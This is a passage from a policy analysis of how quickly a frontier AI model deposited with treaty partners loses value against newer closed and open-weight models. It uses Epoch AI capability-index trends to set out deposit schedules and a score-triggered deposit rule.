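The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a rough measure of how fast the partners' copy loses value. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds a rise of about 15 points a year, measured from April 2024.

A three-month-old copy would trail the newest model by 3.5 points. That is slightly less than the 4-point gap between two OpenAI models in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

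Partners should also compare the copy with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 these models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. The two figures don't quite match, because at 14 points a year an 8-point gap takes about seven months to close. The table shows both.

| Age of the copy | Behind the newest model | Against public models, if they lag by four months | Against public models, if they lag by 8 points |
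|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 points | 4 months ahead | 8 points ahead |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 1 month ahead | 4.5 points ahead |
| 6 months | 7 points | 2 months behind | 1 point ahead |
| 12 months | 14 points | 8 months behind | 6 points behind |

After a year, the copy is worth almost nothing as insurance, because partners could download something better. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* likewise predicted that any frontier capability would probably be widely available in less than a year.

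The evidence on the six-month row is mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months on cyber tasks, which matter a lot to governments, and at about seven on a test of visual reasoning. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a copy would keep its lead longer. By contrast, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models profitable.

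To stay ahead of public models, partners need a new copy at least every four months on the cautious estimate, or every seven on the generous one. They also need some margin, because the breach might come just before a deposit is due. With quarterly deposits, the last copy could be three months old, which leaves one to four months before public models match it. With monthly deposits, the partners would have three to six months, which is roughly the time they would need to train their own successor by linking their sites.

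If a ban on frontier training outside the project also stopped the release of powerful open models, public models would stop improving and the partners' copy would stay ahead of them. But the partners would still fall behind the leading state, and the ban would have to bind China, where the open models GLM and Kimi are developed.

### If progress speeds up or slows down

These estimates depend on the pace of AI progress. The next table compares the current pace with the roughly 8 points a year that Epoch measured before April 2024, and with twice the current pace. The last column assumes that public models start 8 points behind and improve as quickly as closed ones.

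| Pace | Behind after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Public models match the copy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 months |
| 14 points a year | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 7 months |
| 28 points a year | 7 | 14 | 28 | 3½ months |

The fast case could be worse for the partners than the last column shows. If only the leading state's own AI sped up its research, public models would keep their present pace and the copy would stay ahead of them for seven months. But the leading state would be 14 points ahead of the copy within six months.

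The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Epoch AI also reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That figure measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much more they discover with it.

The case for expecting a slowdown is that larger computing projects take longer to build. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch estimates that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. On the trend at the time, one company would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of computing by about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. With fewer chips than expected, researchers could run fewer experiments and would find improvements more slowly.

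That slowdown had not appeared in the figures by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year, though more slowly than in 2023. The record for a single data centre was doubling every seven months. The capability index is not strong evidence for either side, because it has risen in a straight line for two years while AI took over more of the research. It covers only models that outsiders can test, so an acceleration inside a company might not show up until later.

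Partners don't have to settle the dispute before they sign. A treaty could require a new deposit whenever the project's best model scores 4 points above the last copy, rather than on a fixed date. At the current pace, deposits would come about every three and a half months. They would come every seven weeks if the pace doubled, and every six months if it fell back to its earlier level. The rule would also need a maximum interval, perhaps three months, in case the leading state kept its best model from the scorers.
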